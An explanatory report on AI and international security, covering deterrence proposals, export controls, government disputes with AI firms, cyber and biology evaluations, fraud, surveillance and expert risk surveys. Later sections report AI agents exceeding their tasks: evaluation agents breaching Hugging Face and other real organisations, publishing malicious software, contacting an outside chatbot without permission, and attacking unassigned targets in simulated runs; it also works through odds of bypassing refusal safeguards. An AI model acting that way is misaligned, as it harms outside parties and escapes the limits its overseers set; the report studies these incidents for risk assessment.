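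False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. If one in twenty large AI projects were a real bid for dominance, and analysts caught 90% of those but wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, they would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects in every thousand, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. Nobody knows the true rates, but real bids are probably rare, and the rarer they are, the larger the share of alarms that are false.

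The critics also say that MAIM lacks clear red lines. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast it with nuclear deterrence, which they think had clearer limits and made attackers easier to identify. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that their proposal does draw a red line at AI systems designing their successors with no human involvement. They add that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

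That example is only partly reassuring, because everyone would notice a power grid failure. But companies are handing research to AI gradually, and an outsider would struggle to tell when the research no longer needed people. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. David Abecassis, one of their critics, thinks it could take days or weeks.

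Escalation is the hardest problem. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a country threatened with the loss of its programme might as well continue, since it would also lose the programme by stopping voluntarily. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage could still slow a determined rival and force it to spend money on protection. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out a danger of such protection in *Against racing to AGI*: if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack, only missiles would be left as a credible threat. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the question of whether AI companies and their scientists would become legal targets in a war.

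Hendrycks and Khoja argue that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They are right that governments can already spy on and sabotage each other's projects, and agreed signals might make them less likely to panic. Their main precedent, American action against Iran's nuclear programme, is weaker because Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. MAIM therefore seems more plausible as a description of covert sabotage than as a way to stop a determined nuclear power.

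### Dependence on Taiwan

An invasion or blockade of Taiwan could cut off most of the world's supply of advanced AI chips, since TSMC makes nearly all of them there. Some analysts think this dependence protects the island because China would lose access to the chips too. But China has had less to lose since November 2024, when TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers under American pressure. If China's government fears that these chips will put the United States ahead, it also has a reason to interrupt the supply. Rendall and colleagues therefore expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

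TSMC has committed $165 billion to factories and research in Arizona. This would make the United States less vulnerable to an interruption in Taiwan's chip supply, but it might also give the United States less reason to defend Taiwan. The damage a wider war would cause remains a strong deterrent either way, and China's claim to the island long predates AI.

### What export controls have achieved

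The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips that fell outside the restrictions, and the government tightened the rules a year later.

According to Nvidia's accounts, China and a few other restricted destinations provided 20–25% of its data-centre revenue before the October 2023 rules, but China's share fell to about 5% in the quarter after they took effect. Nvidia responded with another weaker chip, the H20, and its sales to China recovered to $17 billion in the year to January 2025, or 13% of total revenue. When the US government restricted the H20 as well in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge.

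The United States then loosened its export controls. In August 2025 the government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 for 25%. In February 2026 Nvidia still left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast. By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying American chips, so lower sales were no longer due to American controls alone.

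Smuggling also weakens the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. China's own production was small compared with American supply. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

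The effect on Chinese AI models looks much smaller than on chips. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Chinese developers have stayed this close with a small fraction of America's compute, partly because catching up takes much less compute than leading.

The shortage of chips may matter more for using AI than for developing it. If two countries had equally good models, but one could run ten times as many copies to work as research assistants, programmers or intelligence analysts, that country would be stronger. Export controls could therefore limit a shift in power towards China even if they fail to keep its best model far behind. But their effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe how many chips China would have bought without them. The controls have also given Chinese companies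 a protected market in which to build replacements.

### States without their own models

A country with no leading AI developer can buy access to foreign models or run an open-weight one. Access to foreign models can end for political reasons. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operated. Open-weight models avoid that risk, but many of the best are Chinese, and the United States can restrict the chips they run on. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries, including some NATO members, but the Trump administration withdrew it four months later.

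Some of these countries have leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. Marciniak argues that controlling such bottlenecks can give a state power that does not come directly from military superiority. A country with no bottleneck, no nuclear weapons and no strong ally is in the weakest position. Russia has nuclear weapons but a weak AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

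### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments built the first nuclear weapons themselves, but private companies build the leading AI models, and armed forces have to buy access on terms both sides accept. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and these two prohibitions later caused a dispute.

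In early 2026 the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. It argued that the law already sets the limits on military action and that a supplier should not be able to veto operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that today's AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law has not kept up with AI, which can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

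According to Amodei, the department had threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential industrial supplies, to force it to remove the restrictions. He called these threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Defense Department and some others up to six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain label the same day. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks. It said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

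Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's label, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second label, made under a different procurement law, while that case continued. The two rulings left Anthropic excluded from Defense Department contracts but free to work with other agencies.

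The dispute shows that the government depends on AI companies as a group more than on any single one. The government found another supplier the same day, though it allowed months for the change. A company far ahead of its competitors would be in a much stronger position. The case also shows how hard it is to decide who should set limits on military AI. A supplier's restrictions could stop an official from misusing it, but they would also let unelected executives decide what an elected government may do.

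### Where talks between the United States and China stand

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement with no means of verification. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit, because a weaker state that was losing ground might be tempted to automate its launch decisions. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

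The talks resumed at a high level in 2026. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. In its statement the following day, China used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

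An incident channel could help with false alarms. If an AI system broke into a foreign network without orders, its government could explain what had happened before the other side treated the break-in as an attack. But the channel would not solve the commitment problem, because a country could still use the talks to gain time while its lead grew. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a binding limit would be much harder to agree on. Military and civilian AI often run on the same chips and software, so inspectors would need access to secrets that neither government wants to reveal.

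## Assessing threats to public safety

Criminals, terrorists and careless developers can harm the public with AI even when no state is involved. An assessment of these threats has to distinguish measured harm, demonstrated capability and forecast harm. Measured harm is loss that somebody has counted, such as stolen money. Demonstrated capability is what a model has done in a test, such as breaking into a network set up for the purpose, where nobody loses anything. Forecast harm is what somebody expects to happen later.

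### How to estimate added harm

Criminals hacked hospitals and robbed pensioners long before they had AI, so the total cost of crime overstates AI's contribution. The relevant quantity is the difference AI makes:

added harm = (N₁ × p₁ × H₁) − (N₀ × p₀ × H₀) − D

N is the number of attempted attacks in a year, p is the chance that an attack succeeds, and H is the average harm from a successful attack. The subscript is 1 if attackers have AI and 0 if they don't. D is the harm that defenders prevent by using AI.

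Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success causes $1 million in harm, for a total of $20 million. If AI raises the success rate to 5%, the total becomes $50 million, so AI has added $30 million. If AI also makes attacks so cheap that the number of attempts doubles, the total becomes $100 million, so AI has added $80 million. If defenders' AI then prevents $60 million of that harm, the net increase due to AI is $20 million.

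Measuring the harm AI adds requires comparing what attackers can do with AI to what they could do using only other tools, including search engines, textbooks and ordinary hacking software. A test that reports only how well people did with AI cannot show added harm. The added harm also depends on the attacker, since a novice may gain a great deal from a model that is no help to an expert.

### What the 2026 cyber tests found

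The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and counts how often a model can take one over without human help. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a range with 32 steps. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

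| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

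The rise from three successes to six could be luck, because ten attempts are very few. A score of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the April version could not finish, and this is better evidence that it had improved.

The Zero Energy results, from December, are much clearer, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12. The range was also harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes stronger security controls and no planted way in, so the models had to find their own. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra's one unfinished run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure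 problem.

Attacks have also become faster and cheaper. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the newer model took just over five hours, presumably in its fastest run. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range.

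### What a simulated network leaves out

Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. AISI switched off some of Windows' built-in defences for technical reasons, the software lacked recent security updates, and a setup error let the models start further inside the network than intended. AISI also disabled the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks. All of this made the test easier than an attack on a well-run company.

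Other omissions made the test harder, because the network had no employees to trick and none of the forgotten old systems that real companies accumulate. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the network may have been more secure than many live ones. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that helps organisations resist attacks, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. But he says the test does not show they could evade a capable security team.

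AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a larger budget, better tools or human guidance could improve them. This fairly describes the models' technical skill, but AISI did not test the models against defended companies, so the results do not establish a minimum success rate against such companies.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security company Irregular, points to the same gap. It reports that the model scored 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score for evading detection was 52%, against 51% for the older model. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, whereas the same model later beat AISI's hardened network every time. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", and AISI's setup error may have helped the model.

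AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. A few months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or less than threefold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. But AISI's test set contains only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI can no longer tell how long a task the best models could handle.

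### From capability to attacks

An attacker who uses a commercial model first has to get past its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would give an attacker a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). But OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to risky ones, so repeated attempts may get a user caught.

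The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor its users or stop them from removing its safeguards. Citing AISI's work, Haigh estimates that open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier and expects models with Astra's cyber skills to be openly available during 2027. The lag was six to ten months in AISI's 2025 tests. If Haigh is right, N could rise sharply next year, because criminals whom OpenAI would refuse could then run a model with those skills themselves.

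IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, with some victims suffering downtime or intrusions. The attackers exploited old weaknesses and had no capabilities beyond those of ordinary hackers, but AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that the rise coincided with the release of free tools for automated security testing. AI has so far mainly raised the number of attempts in the formula.

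Official counts do not yet show a rise in serious incidents. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC received 1,831 reports in the year to August 2026, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 as nationally significant. The previous year's nationally significant total was 204. But the latest period ends just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks, and the counts do not distinguish minor disruptions from disasters. One attack during that period, on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, involved no known use of AI and cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion.

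In November 2026 a cyberattack disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports that several services were still offline two days after staff detected the attack. Pensions and benefits continued as normal, and the department had found no evidence that personal details had been compromised. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, and he ordered an urgent investigation and a rapid review of defences across government. The disruption is documented, but AI's role in it remains an official suspicion because nobody has publicly identified the tools or the attackers.

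The NCSC also forecasts that AI-powered malware is highly likely to be used in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware gangs attacked hospitals and pipelines without AI, so even a correct forecast would not show how much harm AI adds. To estimate that, an analyst would need to know whether AI had made such attacks more frequent or recovery slower.

Defenders also benefit from these skills. When AISI tried several frontier models on a copy of its own systems, every one found weaknesses worth fixing. But finding a weakness reduces harm only once someone fixes it. Haigh recommends fixing flaws within hours, which is unrealistic for a water company whose old control system cannot be updated without a shutdown. D may therefore be large for a technology firm and close to zero for some essential services, which makes it harder to decide whether to restrict or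 widen access to these models.

### AI agents that reached real systems

Some computer break-ins in 2026 had no human attacker. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR later reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. It also reported that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

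On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software published by one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. In a smaller incident at AISI on 28 July, security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off the developer's filters, so the test did not represent the product the public uses.

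The companies and the US government both responded. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, then paused much more of it in September after an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot without permission. The Associated Press linked that second pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, and the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating the main AI companies. That investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach.

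Counting likely attackers would miss these cases, because nobody intended them. They need a separate estimate:

accidental harm = number of agent runs × chance of unauthorised action per run × average harm

If a company ran an AI model a million times a month and one run in 100,000 went wrong, it would have ten incidents a month. The rate may be much higher under some conditions. The Next Web reported in September that an early version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of AISI's simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had turned off OpenAI's cyber filters, so the rate in ordinary use is probably far lower. But the newer model was more capable and carried out these attacks more often, and both increase the expected harm.

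### Applying the method to biology

Biological attacks are much rarer than cyberattacks but could be far more harmful, so even a tiny change in an attack's chance of success can matter. If ten groups tried to cause an epidemic, AI raised each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, and each epidemic killed a million people, AI would add 10,000 expected deaths. These numbers are invented, and there is no record of AI-assisted epidemics that could be used to estimate the real ones.

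Researchers can measure part of p with an experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models for laboratory tasks modelled on producing a virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%).

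The trial shows no sign of a large benefit, but too few people finished to rule one out. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval for the AI group's success rate of about a fifth to nearly three times the internet group's rate. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

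Another reason for caution is that the participants used models available in mid-2025, and such results can go out of date quickly. For example, no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts. Progress may be slower in biology, because a person still has to handle the equipment and learn from failed attempts, while a hacking agent can try again within seconds. Only a new trial could show whether better advice can make up for a lack of practical skill.

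The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who start with a much higher chance of success and might use AI for the one part of a project that lies outside their specialty. Defenders also respond more slowly to biological threats than to cyberattacks, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes months, while a company can update its software overnight. Experts' estimates of the probability of mass harm depend largely on guesses about trained biologists and these delays, which the trial was not designed to measure.

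### Fraud

Fraud has the best official loss figures, though most of them cover all fraud, whether or not it involved AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded losses of $16.6 billion in 2024, up from $12.5 billion in 2023. The number of complaints fell slightly, so the average loss per complaint rose by about 36%, to roughly $19,300. The Federal Trade Commission separately recorded losses of $12.5 billion in 2024, but adding the two totals would count some victims twice.

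If AI had caused the entire increase in the FBI's figure, it would have added $4.1 billion to reported losses. Its actual contribution was probably much smaller, since cryptocurrency investment scams were already growing and many require only patience and a fake website. However, many victims never report fraud, and those who do may not know that the voice on the phone was AI-generated.

AI fraud can cause large losses. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues. Experiments give a better idea of how AI changes the success rate of fraud. Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent deceptive emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who received messages written automatically by AI, 54% clicked the link, the same rate as for messages written by human experts, compared with 12% for generic spam. These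 rates are imprecise because each group had only about 25 people. But they suggest that AI lets unskilled fraudsters succeed as often as experts, and that it helps skilled ones mainly by saving them time.

Governments and banks also benefit from AI. The US Treasury credited machine learning with recovering $1 billion in cheque fraud in the 2024 fiscal year. Most of that money belonged to the government, so recovering it does not compensate a pensioner who loses money in an investment scam, even if the gain and the loss cancel out in a national total.

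### Surveillance as a safety measure

Police can use AI to find suspects, trace money and search recordings that nobody has time to watch. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025. Its cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced 2,077 alerts, ten of which the force counted as false. Officers would have caught some of those 962 people without the cameras, so the number of arrests doesn't measure how many crimes the cameras prevented.

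Rare crimes are harder to detect this way. Suppose a system monitors 50 million people to find 500 who are planning attacks, catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 495 plotters and about 50,000 innocent people. Police who rely on human investigators could not follow up so many leads, which gives them a reason to avoid such a system. AI agents could investigate every lead, which would remove this practical limit on mass surveillance.

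A more accurate facial recognition system is still dangerous, because one that reliably finds robbers can also find protesters. Whoever chooses the names on the watchlist gains a power that extends well beyond catching robbers. In the Chinese evidence mentioned earlier, purchases of facial recognition reduced later unrest, which shows that governments can use it this way.

Democracies have also stretched surveillance powers beyond their purpose. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. A court opinion released in 2023 found that the FBI had misused the resulting database more than 278,000 times, including to search for protesters and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Singapore's government promised to use its Covid-19 contact-tracing data only to trace infections,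 then acknowledged in 2021 that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations.

The American case also shows that outside supervision can work. A court found the misuse, the FBI tightened its rules, and its searches for information about Americans fell by more than 90%. But the court could find the misuse because the FBI had kept records that judges could compel it to produce. An unaccountable government could use the same database without that check, and could cite a real cyberattack or biological threat to justify expanding it. An estimate of added harm that includes only money and deaths would count any resulting fall in crime as a gain and omit the government's increased power.

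## Comparing these harms with catastrophic scenarios

The harms from AI range from fraud losses to human extinction, and ranking them by probability alone will put the smaller harms first. A fair comparison also needs the size of each harm, how long it would last, and how much of it would have happened without AI. Most available probabilities come from surveys of experts, and each survey defines catastrophe differently.

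### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 of the specialists.

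The study covered 24 risks over five years, up to September 2030. For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so 20 points on the top level meant a 20% chance of catastrophe. The experts did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table shows the average chance of catastrophic harm.

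| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11–19% | 11% |

The 17% for environmental harm comes from trade publication PPC Land's report on the study. The range for inequality and unemployment is an inference from the other results. Mitigation reduced the expected severity of every risk, and the largest cuts in the chance of catastrophe, 8 to 10 percentage points, were all for other risks. The chance for inequality and unemployment was 11% after mitigation, so it was probably between 11% and 19% before.

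"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and hacking, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or an AI system's own goals. An AI-designed virus could count under both. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. The risks overlap and share causes, and Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the probabilities as if the risks were independent, which would give at least an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

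The order of the top risks is also uncertain. The 95% interval is 17–26% for dangerous capabilities and 12–25% for power centralisation, so a different panel of similar experts might have reversed them. Averages can hide disagreement. If 60 experts gave a risk a 5% chance of catastrophe and 20 gave it 57%, the average would be 18%, even though no expert gave an estimate near that. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as power centralisation.

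Experts estimated that mitigation would cut the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation by 39%, compared with 43% for weapons and cyberattacks. This difference is too small to show that power centralisation is much harder to reduce than these security risks. The description of the mitigation scenario was also very short, so experts may have imagined different measures, from a voluntary code to a strict law.

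The figures may be too high because of who answered. People who worry about a risk are more likely to study it and to answer a survey about it, and the experts rated only risks in their own fields. The researchers invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues, and 163 took part. However, the experts answered before AI agents broke into real companies in 2026, and some might give higher figures now.

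It is also unclear how much AI adds to each risk. In a comment on *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), an online summary by one of the study's organisers, Vasco Grilo asked whether the answers would change much if they covered every source of risk. If they wouldn't, AI might be blamed for disasters that would have happened without it.

### What the study counts as catastrophic

The experts judged severity on ten scales, including deaths, financial loss, human rights and democracy. The top level starts at more than one million deaths, at $100 billion in financial losses, or at "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". According to the guide to the results by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, experts had to use the highest level that applied on any scale. A risk therefore counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level on just one scale.

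These thresholds are very far apart. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $13.7 million in 2024, based on what people pay for small reductions in risk. For example, if 100,000 people each paid $137 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, a million deaths equal $13.7 trillion, or 137 times the financial threshold. A worldwide figure would be lower because people in poorer countries can afford to pay less for safety, but even at $2 million per life, a million deaths would equal 20 times the financial threshold.

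Ordinary economic events can reach $100 billion. If two million people each lost a year's pay of $50,000, their losses would add up to that much. Such a recession would be serious for those workers, but few people would compare it to a million deaths. If falls in share prices count as losses, Nvidia's shareholders alone lost almost $600 billion on one day in January 2025. Saeri and colleagues started with a threshold of $10 billion and raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

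The democracy scale has the opposite problem because it places "Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover" only at the fourth level, alongside financial losses of $100 million to $10 billion. A coup in a single large country could therefore rank below a $100 billion fraud. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in, which is at the top level, may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

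The full name of the power centralisation category is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and its definition includes greater inequality. An expert could have given it a high rating because of monopoly profits, a global dictatorship or anything in between, so the 18% is not the chance that a small group takes over the world.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that most risk-management frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years "intolerable". Under one such framework, the US Bureau of Reclamation sees increasing reason to act once a dam's annual chance of failure exceeds about 1 in 10,000. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, or 200 times as high. But engineers base their estimates on flood records and measurements of the dam, while the 10% is an average of experts' opinions about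 events that might cause only financial losses. The comparison is a good argument for stricter safety rules only if the experts were thinking mainly of mass deaths.

### Forecasting tournaments

Participants in forecasting tournaments give far lower probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about politics and economics. Participants forecast alone, then in teams, and could earn prizes for accuracy and for persuading others. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave it 3%.

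The tournament also included questions about catastrophes, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. That is about 800 million people, or 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths.

| | Delphi study | Forecasting tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A million deaths, $100 billion, or a similar level on eight other scales | Death of 10% of humanity |
| Who answered | Specialists, on their own fields | Superforecasters and experts |
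| Kind of average | Mean | Median |
| Highest chance from AI by 2030 | 21.5% | 0.35% |

The two sets of figures may not even conflict. Suppose the chance of a disaster that kills more than x people is

P(x) = 21% × (x ÷ 1 million)^(−0.6)

The formula gives 21% at a million deaths and 0.38% at 800 million, the latter close to the tournament's highest figure. One person could therefore give both answers without contradiction. The formula can't be used to convert one figure into the other, because the exponent is invented and some experts in the Delphi study were thinking about money or rights instead of deaths.

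Putting both sets of estimates in one ranking would be misleading. The Delphi study's 18% for power centralisation is 47 times the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, but this doesn't mean power centralisation is 47 times as likely to ruin the future. A permanent world dictatorship that killed nobody would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but not in the tournament. To rank the two risks, researchers would need to ask the same people about both, with the same deadline and definitions of equal severity.

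Saeri and colleagues report that their results are consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is a loose test, since a true chance of 2% would be within an order of magnitude of an estimate of 20%.

It is unclear which group to trust more. Superforecasters have better records than specialists, but those records come from questions that resolve within a year or two. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters more so. This weakens the case for the superforecasters' low estimates of the risk, though people who forecast capabilities well might still forecast disasters poorly.

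More discussion does not seem to resolve the disagreement. In a later project, the institute had 22 people, some worried about AI and others sceptical of the danger, examine each other's arguments at length. Afterwards, the median worried participant still put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

### A worked comparison of expected losses

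If an analyst has probabilities on a common basis, the simplest comparison multiplies each one by the size of the harm:

expected loss = probability × share of output lost × years

A 10% chance of losing 3% of output for ten years has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.03 × 10, or 0.03 years of output. Extinction ends all output, so if humanity would otherwise have lasted another T years, a 0.1% chance of extinction has an expected loss of 0.001 × T years of output. This is the larger loss if T exceeds 30.

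Economists usually count future losses for less than present ones. If r is the annual discount rate minus the growth rate of output, then T years of output are worth

(1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ r

years of output today, and an endless future is worth 1 ÷ r. The table changes some of the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Economic loss, in years of output | Extinction, in years of output |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting, future of 30 years | 0.030 | 0.030 |
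| No discounting, future of 1,000 years | 0.030 | 1.0 |
| The same, with a 0.01% chance of extinction | 0.030 | 0.10 |
| Discount rate of 1%, endless future | 0.029 | 0.10 |
| Discount rate of 3%, endless future | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| Discount rate of 5%, endless future | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Discount rate of 3%, permanent economic loss | 0.10 | 0.033 |

At discount rates above about 4.1%, the ten-year economic loss outweighs the extinction risk, however long humanity would have lasted. Many philosophers reject such rates for human lives, because at 3% one death today counts as much as 20 deaths a century from now. But even someone who values all generations equally has a reason to discount slightly, since something else might end humanity first. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on climate change, used 0.1% a year for this reason. At that rate, the extinction risk is equivalent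 to losing about one year of output, over 30 times the economic loss.

Duration matters even more than the discount rate. If the 3% loss is permanent, the expected loss is three times that from the extinction risk at every discount rate, because both losses last equally long. Whether an economic or political harm can be reversed may therefore matter more than its size in the first few years.

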